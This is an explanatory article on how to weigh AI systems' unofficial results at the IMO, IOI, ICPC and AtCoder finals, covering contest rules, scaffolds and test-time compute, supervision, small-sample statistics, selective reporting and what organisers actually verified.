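# Weighing AI results from unofficial entries in human competitions

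## How the contests work and how AI systems enter them

Since 2024, AI companies have been running their systems on problems from mathematics olympiads and programming contests and reporting the results in the contests' own terms, such as a silver-medal score, a gold-medal score or a first place. These runs are *unofficial entries*, meaning that an AI system works on a contest's problems, with or without the organisers' cooperation, but its score does not count in the human ranking. The contests attract developers because they provide hard new problems every year, along with the scores of very strong people on the same problems.

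In July 2024 Google reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Two years later the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced full marks, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026). Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had given the same 2026 problems to four leading models and that all four had scored 42 out of 42. A perfect olympiad score is therefore no longer remarkable in itself, and its value as evidence about a particular system depends on how the company ran the test. Contests also differ in how they award points and in how much contestants learn before time runs out.

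### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Each country can send up to six school students to the IMO. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Participating countries propose the problems, which must be new, and a Jury of team leaders picks six from a confidential shortlist. The answers are written proofs. Chen (2026) points out in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that, unlike in exams where only the final result matters, the argument must have no logical errors or missing conditions.

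Each proof earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. A team's leader and deputy assess their own students' scripts, and *coordinators*, the official graders whom the host provides, assess the same scripts independently. Both sides use a marking scheme that the Jury approved before the contest. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to agree on a mark. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then, if needed, to the chief coordinator and finally to the Jury.

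No fixed score earns a medal. At most half the contestants receive medals, unless two thirds of the Jury approve more, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve (one sixth of one half). For the 666 contestants of 2026, that means at most 333 medals and about 55 golds. The ratio is only approximate, and around 10 per cent of contestants won gold in 2025, according to Dawn (2025).

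The *gold threshold* is the lowest score that earns gold in a given year. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists it as 29 for 2026, with 23 points needed for silver and 16 for bronze. One British student scored exactly 29, with four complete solutions and one point on the sixth problem. Seven contestants had perfect scores of 42, so "gold-medal level" that year covered any score from 29 to 42.

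Contestants get almost no feedback during the exam. They may send written questions to the Jury in the first half hour, and the Jury decides on the replies, but nobody tells them whether a proof is right. A student with two candidate proofs of the same statement, or one proof with a doubtful step, has to judge the work alone.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

School students also compete at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where they write programs instead of proofs. Under the IOI (2026) contest rules, contestants have five hours to solve three tasks on each of two days. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. A task's points are split among subtasks, so contestants can earn some of them for a partial solution.

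The grading system runs each submitted C++ program on hidden test cases, with limits on time and memory. A program's score for a subtask is generally its lowest score on any test case in that subtask, so failing one test case can lose all the subtask's points. A contestant who submits several programs keeps the best score for each subtask. Suppose one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40. The contestant scores 30 + 40 = 70 for the task, although each program earned only 40 in total.

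A contestant may make at most 50 submissions per task, and no more than one a minute until the last 15 minutes. After each submission, the grading system shows the score for every subtask. For any subtask not fully solved, it also shows the number of one of the lowest-scoring test cases and a reason, such as incorrect output or running out of time. The contents of the test cases stay hidden, and building a program around test data deduced from this feedback counts as cheating. Contestants can still use the feedback to try an idea, find out which part of it fails, and fix it. The IOI awards its medals in roughly the same proportions as the IMO.

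### The ICPC World Finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. They reach the World Finals through regional contests, and the ICPC admits only one team from each institution. According to UMich Programming Team's *A Typical ICPC Styled Contest*, a team typically has three members, who share one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals in Baku had 12 problems, and CPHOF (2025), an archive of programming contests, lists 139 teams in its standings.

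The judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit, and the team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lowest total time. For each problem it solves, a team is charged the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected submission. ICPC's *Judging Notes NAC2024* (2024), written for the North America Championship, give the example of a team that solves one problem after 60 minutes and another after 120, for a total of 180. One rejected submission on either problem before it was solved would raise the total to 200. Rejected submissions on a problem the team never solves add no time, as Ateneo's *Contest Rules* for a regional contest state.

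The tie-break can decide places near the top. St. Petersburg State University won the 2025 World Finals by solving 11 problems. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University each solved 10, but Tokyo came second because its penalty was 1,116 minutes and Beijing Jiaotong's was 1,425. The top four teams at the World Finals receive gold medals, and Tsinghua University came fourth that year with 9 problems solved.

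Teams learn the result of each submission during the contest. Stanford's *Honor code*, the rules page of a contest that uses World Finals scoring, lists failures that carry a 20-minute penalty, including a wrong answer, a crash and exceeding the time or memory limit. Teams get less feedback than IOI contestants because a rejected program earns no partial points to show how close it came.

### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

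AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites a dozen or so of the world's best competitors to its annual finals, which have two divisions. In the algorithm division, as in the ICPC, a program must compute exact answers efficiently, but harder problems are worth more points. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, for a total of 8,300. The judge evaluates submissions during the contest, and each incorrect one adds five minutes to the competitor's time, which is used to break ties.

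In the heuristic division, competitors work on one open-ended optimisation problem and look for the best solution they can find rather than a provably correct one. The 2026 contest ran over two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), competitors could resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait and follow a provisional ranking as they worked. After the contest, AtCoder tested each competitor's last valid submission on new inputs to decide the final ranking, so tuning a program to the provisional inputs was a poor strategy.

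Both divisions in 2026 included an exhibition match against an AI agent from OpenAI, with a bonus of 600,000 yen for any human who beat it and finished first. Nobody won the bonus, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

### What enters when an AI system enters

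A typical recent entry is built around a *reasoning model*, a language model that its developer has trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A *scaffold* is the program that prompts the model, runs many copies in parallel, checks their output and chooses among the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the company's 2026 AtCoder system as a model with a small "harness", another word for a scaffold. The harness was meant to increase *test-time compute*, the computing used to answer the problems rather than to train the model. Longer reasoning and more parallel copies both increase it. The Japanese company Sakana AI combined several developers' models in the agent that won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests.

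Using a scaffold makes it necessary to distinguish attempts from submissions, which human contestants rarely need to do. An *attempt* is one complete try at a problem, even if no one outside the system sees it. A *submission* is an answer sent to the contest's judge or graders. *Answer selection* is the step that picks which attempts to submit. In a programming contest, the scaffold can run candidate programs on its own tests if the system can execute code, as OpenAI's could at the 2025 ICPC finals according to Willison (2025). It can also use the judge's verdict on one submission to improve the next. At the IMO, the system receives no verdict, so it must recognise a sound proof without outside help.

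A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, so a computer can verify every step. That removes doubt about the reasoning, provided that the formal statement matches the problem on the contest paper. Google DeepMind's 2024 IMO entry relied in part on Lean. The proofs in the company's 2025 entry were in ordinary English, so people had to mark them.

Entries also differ in supervision. In a *supervised entry*, organisers or another independent party observe the system while it runs. In a *self-run entry*, the developer runs the test with no outside observer. The IOI had both kinds in 2025. One company competed on site, watched by staff, while others took part online, where verification was "only by the honour system", according to committee minutes published by the IOI (2025).

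Organisers can take part in an AI entry without seeing the system run, for example by releasing the problems at an agreed time or judging the submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's submissions at the 2025 ICPC finals went straight to an official judge, in parallel with those of the human teams. Google's Gemini ran remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. OpenAI had much less contact with the organisers for its entry at the 2025 IMO, where three former medallists marked the proofs, according to The Himalaya Times (2025).

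The main entries since 2024 are these:

| Date | Contest | Developer | Score | Who ran it | Who graded it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | IMO | Google DeepMind | 4 of 6 problems (silver level) | Google DeepMind | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | GMA News |
| Sept. 2024 | IOI | OpenAI | 49th percentile, just short of bronze | OpenAI | Automatic tests | The Decoder |
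| July 2025 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | OpenAI | 2nd place | OpenAI, during the contest | AtCoder's judge | Understanding AI |
| July 2025 | IMO | OpenAI | 35 of 42 (gold level) | OpenAI | Three former IMO medallists | The Himalaya Times |
| July 2025 | IMO | Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 (gold level) | Google DeepMind | IMO graders, according to the IMO president | Dawn |
| July–Aug. 2025 | IOI | OpenAI | Gold level; 6th against 330 humans | OpenAI, online | Automatic tests | The Decoder |
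| Sept. 2025 | ICPC World Finals | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | OpenAI, during the contest | Official ICPC judge | The Decoder |
| Sept. 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems (gold level) | Google DeepMind, remotely, with organisers' guidance | Judging under ICPC rules | Willison |
| Dec. 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI | 1st, ahead of 804 humans | Sakana AI, during the contest | AtCoder's judge | Sakana AI |
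| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | OpenAI | 1st place | OpenAI, in an exhibition match | AtCoder's judge | Understanding AI |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, algorithm | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems; 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human | OpenAI, in an exhibition match | AtCoder's judge | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | IMO | Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 | Xiaohongshu | IMO organisers, according to the company | GMA News |
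| July 2026 | IMO | Huawei | 100 per cent | Huawei | No grader named in the report | GMA News |

### What usually rests on the developer's word

Outsiders usually find it hard to tell how much computing power an AI system used to get its score. A contest's time limit restricts the hours a system may use, but not the number of machines it may run on during those hours. After the 2025 IMO, its president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the AI models had used.

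The number of programs an AI system tried is equally hard to establish. The IOI's cap and the ICPC's time penalties apply to submissions, which the judge can count. But a system that submits one program may have written and discarded thousands of others, and only the developer's records would show this.

Dolinar gave the same warning about human involvement. A person might restart a stalled run, reword a problem or choose between two answers, and the finished solution would look the same. Staff in the room can rule out much of this. According to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), the organisers of the 2025 IOI could not guarantee the extent of human intervention in the entries that companies ran off site.

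Grading depends most on the kind of contest. When a programming contest's own judge runs the code, the developer has little influence over the score. A proof needs a human marker or a formal check, and a developer that recruits its own markers also reports their verdict. Even the involvement of IMO graders may mean less than it seems. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), who graded at that olympiad, objected to calling AI solutions "officially graded" when a few individual coordinators had looked over them. If the developer publishes the proofs, other mathematicians can at least mark them again.

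## Work out what the score could show at best

"Our model reached gold-medal level" can mean several things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others, so it makes sense to start with the company's own wording. For example, OpenAI's announcement after the 2025 IMO, made by its researcher Alexander Wei, contained several separate claims. Wei wrote that the model had solved five of the six problems under the contestants' rules, with no tools or internet access. He credited general-purpose training methods rather than techniques built for olympiads. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he also called the model experimental and said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

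### Five claims in one announcement

An announcement like this can contain up to five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What outsiders had for OpenAI's 2025 IMO entry |
|---|---|---|
| The system solved these problems | Complete answers that others can mark or check by computer | Published proofs for five problems |
| It did so under the contestants' conditions | An observer, or full records of time, tools, help and attempts | OpenAI's description |
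| It would do about as well on a fresh paper | Scores on several other new papers | One paper of six problems |
| It is a general system | Details of its training, and results from the same system in other subjects | OpenAI's description |
| Other people can use it | A released model that reaches the same score at a known price | No release planned for several months |

Published proofs largely establish that the problems were solved, whether or not the reader trusts the company. Dolinar, the IMO's president, said in the 2025 closing statement that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it. But he also warned about computing and human help, and said the IMO could not validate "whether the results can be reproduced". A mathematician copied the statement into *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) opened.

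The claims can be true or false independently. For example, a system might obey every exam rule and still cost too much for anyone to use. A cheap public model might solve every exam problem, but only after a week of computing, which is more time than any contestant would get.

Generality is especially hard to judge from a contest score, because a system built only for olympiads could produce the same proofs as one that can reason about anything. In July 2025 outsiders could not try OpenAI's system on other work. The company had not even named it, so Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, called it "OpenAI-IMO" for convenience. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warned in Jiang's discussion against inferring research ability from olympiad success. He had arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and had been in no position to help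 the research mathematicians there. Judging whether an AI system can help them requires evidence from research, which an olympiad paper does not provide.

Claims about availability are often promises. Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 was still a beta version when the company announced its perfect score in July 2026. Chen reported that the company said it would release the model openly "in the near future" but gave no further details. A run by an outsider is better evidence that other people can get the result. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das gave that year's exam paper to four models, developed by OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI.

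### Tao's argument about conditions

The mathematician Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a boy and later a Fields Medal, made the best-known argument for taking the exam conditions seriously. In a Mastodon thread in July 2025, he objected to treating AI capability as a single quantity, with a task either within reach of current tools or not. He wrote that what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance it gets and how people report the results.

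Tao made the point with a human team and its leader, who is often a professional mathematician and takes no part in the exam. He asked how the difficulty of the contest would change if the organisers relaxed the format. The students might get several days for each question instead of four and a half hours for three questions. Or they might keep the official time limit but sit inside a machine that lets months or years pass for them. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow textbooks, computer algebra and internet searches, or steer a student away from an approach that looks hopeless. All six students might work on the same problem and share their partial progress. Each might give a solution to the leader, who submits only the best one. If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the leader might withdraw the team without anyone learning that it took part.

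The students still write the solutions in every version. But Tao argued that a student or team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of the other conditions.

A student with a 30% chance of solving each of the six problems has about a 1% chance of solving at least five. Suppose six such students work separately, and their leader submits a correct solution whenever any of them has one. The chance of solving a given problem rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, and the chance of solving at least five rises to about 85%, even though no student has improved. This is a best case because it assumes that the students' successes are independent and that the leader can always recognise a correct proof.

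Most of Tao's changes have counterparts in real AI entries. Running many processors in parallel corresponds to his time machine, and parallel copies of a model can correspond to the six students. Google's 2024 entry needed several days of computing, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), and people had to translate the problems into formal notation for it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compared choosing the best of many AI answers to students pooling their work, and noted that human scores would probably improve if students worked that way.

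Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test method. He would not comment on self-reported scores whose methodology the company had not disclosed in advance. He did not accuse anyone of cheating, and he later added that his remarks were not about any single result.

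Some commentators replied that Tao was overlooking the main achievement. Almost any teenager given extra time, teammates and hints would still score close to zero, they said, so a machine that writes five correct proofs has done something remarkable whatever the conditions. On this view, the conditions matter mainly for comparing one model with another. In the comments on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a defender of Tao answered that he had only described what a comparison needs to meet a professional research standard. OpenAI was entitled to promote its product, the defender said, but Tao had no obligation to join in.

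Tao's critics are right that five correct proofs were impressive in 2025. His argument is consistent with that, because it concerns what we can infer from the proofs about the system's strength relative to other systems and to people. That point has become stronger now that several models can solve a whole competition paper.

### How much six problems can show

Even if the conditions were beyond reproach, a score on one competition paper would give only a rough idea of how well the system would do next time. Suppose the system has an underlying success rate, *p*, the share of problems it would solve over an endless series of similar papers. Five out of six is 83%, but systems with quite different values of *p* could get that score on one paper.

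A 95% confidence interval shows how different. It keeps the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the result and leaves out those that would make it very surprising. For five out of six, the exact method (known as Clopper–Pearson) finds the two ends like this:

- At the low end, the chance of solving five or more is only 2.5%. The equation is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.36.
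- At the high end, the chance of solving five or fewer is only 2.5%. The equation is 1 − *p*⁶ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.996.

The interval therefore runs from about 36% to 99.6%. A system at the bottom would solve about two problems on an average paper, and one at the top would solve almost every problem.

Even a perfect score leaves a wide interval. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Setting *p*¹² = 0.025 gives an interval of about 74% to 100%. Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced a result of six out of six in 2026, for which the interval is 54% to 100%. To raise the low end to 90%, a system would have to solve 36 problems in a row, the equivalent of six complete olympiads.

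Combining contests would give a larger sample of a system's performance only if the same system entered all of them, with the same scaffold and similar computing power. Developers change their systems every few months, so a company's run of good results in a single summer may come from several different systems.

### The difficulty of the 2025 paper

The calculation treats each problem as an independent trial with the same chance of success, *p*. But olympiad organisers deliberately choose problems of different difficulty, and a system's success rate can vary too much across them for a single value of *p* to describe it. *Math competitions*, a chart from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows this variation. On the group's combined difficulty scale, publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, while GPT-5 solved over 67% of problems rated 6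 to 7.

The 2025 IMO paper was an extreme case. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale called MOHS, where higher numbers mean harder problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists his ratings for the six problems, in order, as 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An IMO paper usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. He classed the other as "brutal", a rating he had given to only two other problems in that time. Google's and OpenAI's systems both solved the first five problems and failed on the last.

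Two hypothetical systems show why this pattern makes prediction difficult. A steady system has a five-in-six chance of solving each problem, whether accessible or hard. An uneven system solves 98% of accessible problems and 5% of hard ones. Both would solve about five problems on average on a paper like the one in 2025. On a paper with four accessible problems and two hard ones, the steady system would still have a 74% chance of solving at least five, while the uneven system would have a 9% chance. The uneven system would usually solve four, for 28 points, which was one point short of gold in both 2024 and 2026.

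The simple interval can therefore mislead in either direction. It makes the uneven system's results on papers like the 2025 one look far less predictable than they are, since that system would solve exactly five problems about 86% of the time. But it does not show that a modest change in the mix of problems could drop the system below gold.

Epoch AI concluded that the results put the systems' ability between "medium" and "brutal", a very wide range, and that other evidence had already placed AI in that range. In May 2025 Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof, the specialised system in Google's 2024 IMO entry, had solved one rated 40. Solving five more problems rated 25 or below could not show that the new language models had overtaken AlphaProof, and the sixth problem was too hard to be a useful test. A similar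 but somewhat easier problem would have been more informative.

People may raise the standard after seeing the score, since almost any result can look unimpressive in hindsight. Epoch AI reduced that risk by writing *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* before the exam. In it, Epoch AI noted that the baseline was already high and tried to separate results that would generate hype from results that would show something new.

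The ratings deserve some caution because they are one coach's judgement of difficulty for people, and different things can be hard for machines. Chen rated Problem 1 the easiest on the paper, but no publicly available model solved it when MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, tried them. Human solvers can reduce it to a small case by noticing that one line must cover a side of a triangle. The experimental systems took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion, and Epoch AI suggested that they lacked anything like that spatial intuition. Problem 3, which Chen rated the hardest of the five, can be solved by the obvious approach of substituting prime numbers, and a public Gemini model solved it when given four tries. So solving Problem 1 may be slightly stronger evidence of the company's systems' ability than its rating of 5 suggests.

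Epoch AI saw a real advance in reliability, noting that the experimental systems had only one submission per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. This finding is more specific than "gold-medal level", and the published proofs support it more directly, although they don't show how each system arrived at its one submission.

The medal adds little information beyond the score. The gold threshold in 2025 was 35, the score for five complete solutions, so each company would have fallen to silver with one point less. Participants in Jiang's discussion noted that 67 contestants reached the threshold, compared with 58 who reached the previous year's threshold of 29.

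In 2024 Google's system solved four problems for 28 points and missed gold by one point. Ralph Furman argued in the same discussion that this was "morally" gold, since a student good enough to solve those four would surely have picked up a point somewhere else. Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who had marked the entry, disagreed. He said that partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. One more point would have changed the headline from silver to gold but barely changed the evidence about Google's system.

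This limits comparisons across years. Google's score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, but the later exam had more accessible problems. The 2025 grader, sragavan99, wrote that the exam varies so much in content and composition that an exact comparison with the previous year's AI models is "essentially impossible". Comparing systems on the same exam avoids that difficulty, but only if they worked under similar conditions.

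### Scores that nobody announces

Even a fair test on a well-chosen paper can mislead if the public hears only about the successes. If five companies enter an olympiad and each has an independent 20% chance of gold, the chance that all five miss is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one wins gold. If only one wins and the others stay silent, readers see one gold and no failures, and will naturally conclude that the winner has a gold-level system, even though its chance of gold on the next comparable paper is still 20%.

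Human contestants, by contrast, can't keep their scores private. An official grader from 2025 wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that even a student's zero on a problem is published, and mentioned this among the concerns about transparency in the AI entries.

Bayes' rule shows how much selective reporting should weaken belief in an announcement. Suppose a company says its system can reach gold under exam conditions, and before the announcement a reader gives this even odds. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that the company will have a result to announce. If it is false, luck or lax conditions might still produce one 10% of the time. The announcement is then nine times as likely if the claim is true, and belief should rise to

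0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

Now suppose that a company with a false claim would have something to announce 50% of the time. The same announcement raises belief only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

The chance of a lucky success can rise from 10% to about 50% without fraud. A company that makes seven separate entries, with different models or in different contests, and has a 10% chance of a lucky success each time, has a 52% chance of at least one. If it publishes only the success, outsiders will see nothing wrong. The company would also be almost certain to have a success to publish if its claim were true, but that adds little to the evidence, and the reader's belief should still reach only about 66%.

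These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any company, but there are signs that the problem is real. Less than three weeks before the 2025 exam, Buzzard wrote in Jiang's discussion that "we have no idea who will submit" or who would keep quiet after doing badly. Patrick Massot reported in the same discussion that the AlphaProof team did not want to compete that year. He said their reasoning was that a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He added that this might be a bluff, and Google did enter, with a Gemini model. Still, a company in that position would have reason to wait for its score before deciding about publicity.

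However, companies do sometimes publish scores below the top medal. OpenAI published its 49th-percentile result from the 2024 IOI, and Google announced a silver after missing gold by a point. Both results were strong for their time, so they don't show whether the companies would have published a poor one. Publishing such scores may become less common as expectations rise, because a silver that would have made headlines in 2024 would embarrass a company now.

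To judge how much selection has taken place, a reader needs to know who entered, and the public record for the 2025 IMO is thin. According to the closing statement, "a selection of AI companies" attended a side event and privately tested closed models on that year's problems. Google DeepMind and Harmonic, whose system writes formal proofs, cooperated with the organisers and published scores. Both solved the same five problems. OpenAI published its score without taking part in that arrangement. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest using Lean about two months earlier and that it had declined, so an invited company didn't necessarily enter. Jiang guessed before the exam that DeepSeek and xAI might also be preparing special systems, but that isn't enough to count either as an entrant that withheld its score. Without a list of the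 companies that tested their models, outsiders can't tell how many, if any, withheld a score.

The first reports from the 2026 IMO had the same limitation. Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first AI developers to announce scores, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* noted that others might follow within days. Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process. Outsiders could check this claim only against scores that companies or organisers had disclosed.

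A list of entrants also lets readers learn from a company that reports nothing. In the first set of odds above, a company with a true claim has a result to announce 90% of the time, and a company with a false one 10% of the time. If a reader knows that a company entered and hears nothing from it once the others have reported, their belief in its claim should fall from 50% to 10%. This assumes that the company is silent because it scored poorly. It may have other reasons to wait, such as an embargo or an unreleased product, so the reader should first ask whether it has finished the test and plans to publish.

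## Find out what the organisers agreed to and what they watched

Contest organisers are usually the best source for who entered, and they may also know when a run started, who was in the room and who marked the answers. But few do everything the word "official" suggests. They may have invited the company, sent it the problems, run its programs on the contest's judging system, marked its proofs, approved its announcement or watched the system run. Each of these supports a different part of the company's claim. An official mark, for example, is good evidence that an answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the system found the answer without help.

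### A disputed embargo at the 2025 IMO

OpenAI did not take part in the 2025 IMO's private event for AI companies. It had declined to compete in Lean, and Noam Brown said nobody had approached it about a version in ordinary language.

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind followed two days later, and Harmonic waited until 28 July. Critics objected that the IMO had asked companies to wait until a week after the ceremony to announce their results, so that the news would not overshadow the students. A coordinator for Problem 6 said the Jury and the coordinators generally felt that OpenAI's timing was rude and inappropriate.

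Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member before posting. He said the board member had asked the company to wait until the ceremony was over, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the board wanted independent experts to verify the results first and the students to get the acclaim they deserved.

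Both accounts may be accurate, since a request to the cooperating companies might not have reached OpenAI, which was not one of them. Either way, the quarrel was mostly about courtesy and has no bearing on whether OpenAI's five proofs were correct, but it revealed how little the organisers had to do with the company's entry. They had not arranged the run or the marking, and they had one conversation with OpenAI about when to publish.

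Google had a closer relationship with the IMO, whose president confirmed the company's 35 points, so readers did not have to rely on markers it had chosen. But his warning about what the IMO could not check also applied to Google. A company can respect an embargo and receive an official mark without anyone from the contest having seen its system run.

### What the IOI could see in 2025

According to the minutes of an IOI committee meeting held around that year's olympiad in Sucre, Bolivia, the president, Sun Teck Tan, told members that AI companies would be competing there. The plan had come out of sponsorship talks after the committee's previous meeting in March, and the committee as a whole had taken no part in it. The former president Ben Burton then raised the backlash over the IMO as a warning. He cited complaints about transparency and lack of notice, and a strong wish to keep the emphasis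 on the students.

Tan said that one company would compete on site and two would take part remotely, starting an hour into each contest day. Nobody had signed an agreement, and only the on-site company had a protocol to follow. The IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) records that Tan later told the General Assembly, where the national delegations vote, that there was one company on site and four elsewhere. More companies may have joined in between. Neither set of minutes names the entrants or gives their scores.

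The on-site company worked at the same time as the students. Staff supervised it and checked, among other things, that its system had no internet access. Without a connection, the system can't look things up or call on a distant data centre, so it has only the computing power the company brought. That may be far more than a contestant gets, but the organisers can at least see the machines.

The organisers could see only what the remote companies sent to their servers. The IOI's technical committee had given the grading software an interface for AI contestants. Software like this can log when each program arrived and how it scored, but not whether an employee saw the previous one fail and suggested a different algorithm.

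Many delegates were angry about how the plan came about. Tan apologised to the Assembly for the lack of communication, which he called his own oversight. New Zealand's delegates wanted the Assembly itself to discuss the contest and hold some kind of vote, and Luxembourg's were mainly concerned about the lack of transparency. Australia's delegates had noticed what some companies were posting about other competitions and asked the committee to enforce its publicity rules strictly. In an informal poll the day before the contest, a solid majority said they were "mostly okay" with going ahead, on the understanding that this did not imply support for future AI contests.

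Delegates became more supportive of an AI competition after discussing it in groups. A second poll then went 32 to 1 in favour, with a strong push to allow only on-site entries. The IOI's scientific committee, which oversees the tasks, also recommended that the IOI officially accept AI results only from on-site entries from then on, to rule out uncontrolled human help and leaked tasks. It preferred that companies bring their own hardware and that the IOI monitor them and enforce limits.

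The scientific committee was therefore unwilling to give official status to future entries like OpenAI's in 2025. A company that calls a remote run an official IOI entry may be correct about that year's arrangements, but the IOI's own experts had already decided they wanted stricter ones.

### The wording that the IOI prescribed

The committee also considered draft rules for what the companies could publish, and no member objected. Each company had to get the IOI's approval for its announcement, and the IOI was not to withhold approval unreasonably. The company also had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony began to publish it. The committee wanted the delay to keep attention on the contestants and to give both sides time to agree on the wording.

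An on-site company could say IOI staff had verified that its run involved "no meaningful human interaction" and followed the contestants' time and submission limits. A remote company could mention the same limits, but it had to state that its participation was "not verified or supervised in any way with regards to human interaction". The committee asked every company to report any human interaction in as much detail as possible, to help it design later contests.

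This is a good model for an announcement because the caveat comes in the same sentence as the claim. It separates the limits an organiser's server can apply from the conditions only an observer can check. But the committee had few ways to enforce it. If the companies still had no signed agreements by then, the IOI was relying on their goodwill and their wish to be invited back.

OpenAI announced its result on 11 August, after the delay had ended. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu reported the sixth-place finish, and the system competed in the online track under the same time and submission limits as the contestants.

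The time and submission limits in this account match what the IOI allowed remote companies to say, but the warning about human interaction is harder to infer. Readers of the committee's minutes will know that "online track" meant an honour system. Others will see a list of rules that the system shared with the students and may well assume that somebody also checked for human help. The IOI's warning would have corrected that assumption. An announcement or news report that omits it gives a stronger impression than the organisers intended.

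Hsu also said that the system had outperformed all the other AI entrants. Under the draft rules, companies could not mention any other AI company in their results. She named no rival, so she may have technically complied, but she still compared the system with its rivals.

The comparison was also difficult to interpret. OpenAI had two rivals by the committee's count and four by Tan's later count. Outsiders did not know which companies they were, and first place among three or five unnamed systems is weak evidence that OpenAI led the industry. One rival, the on-site company, had worked under supervision and without an internet connection. If it scored lower, the stricter conditions may have been part of the reason.

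### What the ICPC vouched for

A month later, Google and OpenAI took part in the ICPC World Finals with the organisers' cooperation. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10. The best human team solved 11, according to the CPHOF standings.

Google, whose system ran remotely, was fairly precise about what the ICPC had checked. Its announcement, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), quoted a warm statement from Bill Poucher, the ICPC's executive director, who said that Gemini had achieved "gold-level results" and called this a key moment for AI tools and academic standards.

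The most useful information came in the last lines of the announcement, after a long list of acknowledgements. The ICPC had confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but its review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". This disclaimer is consistent with Poucher's praise, which was about the result rather than how Google got it. Still, a reader who stopped at the praise could easily think the ICPC had approved the whole entry.

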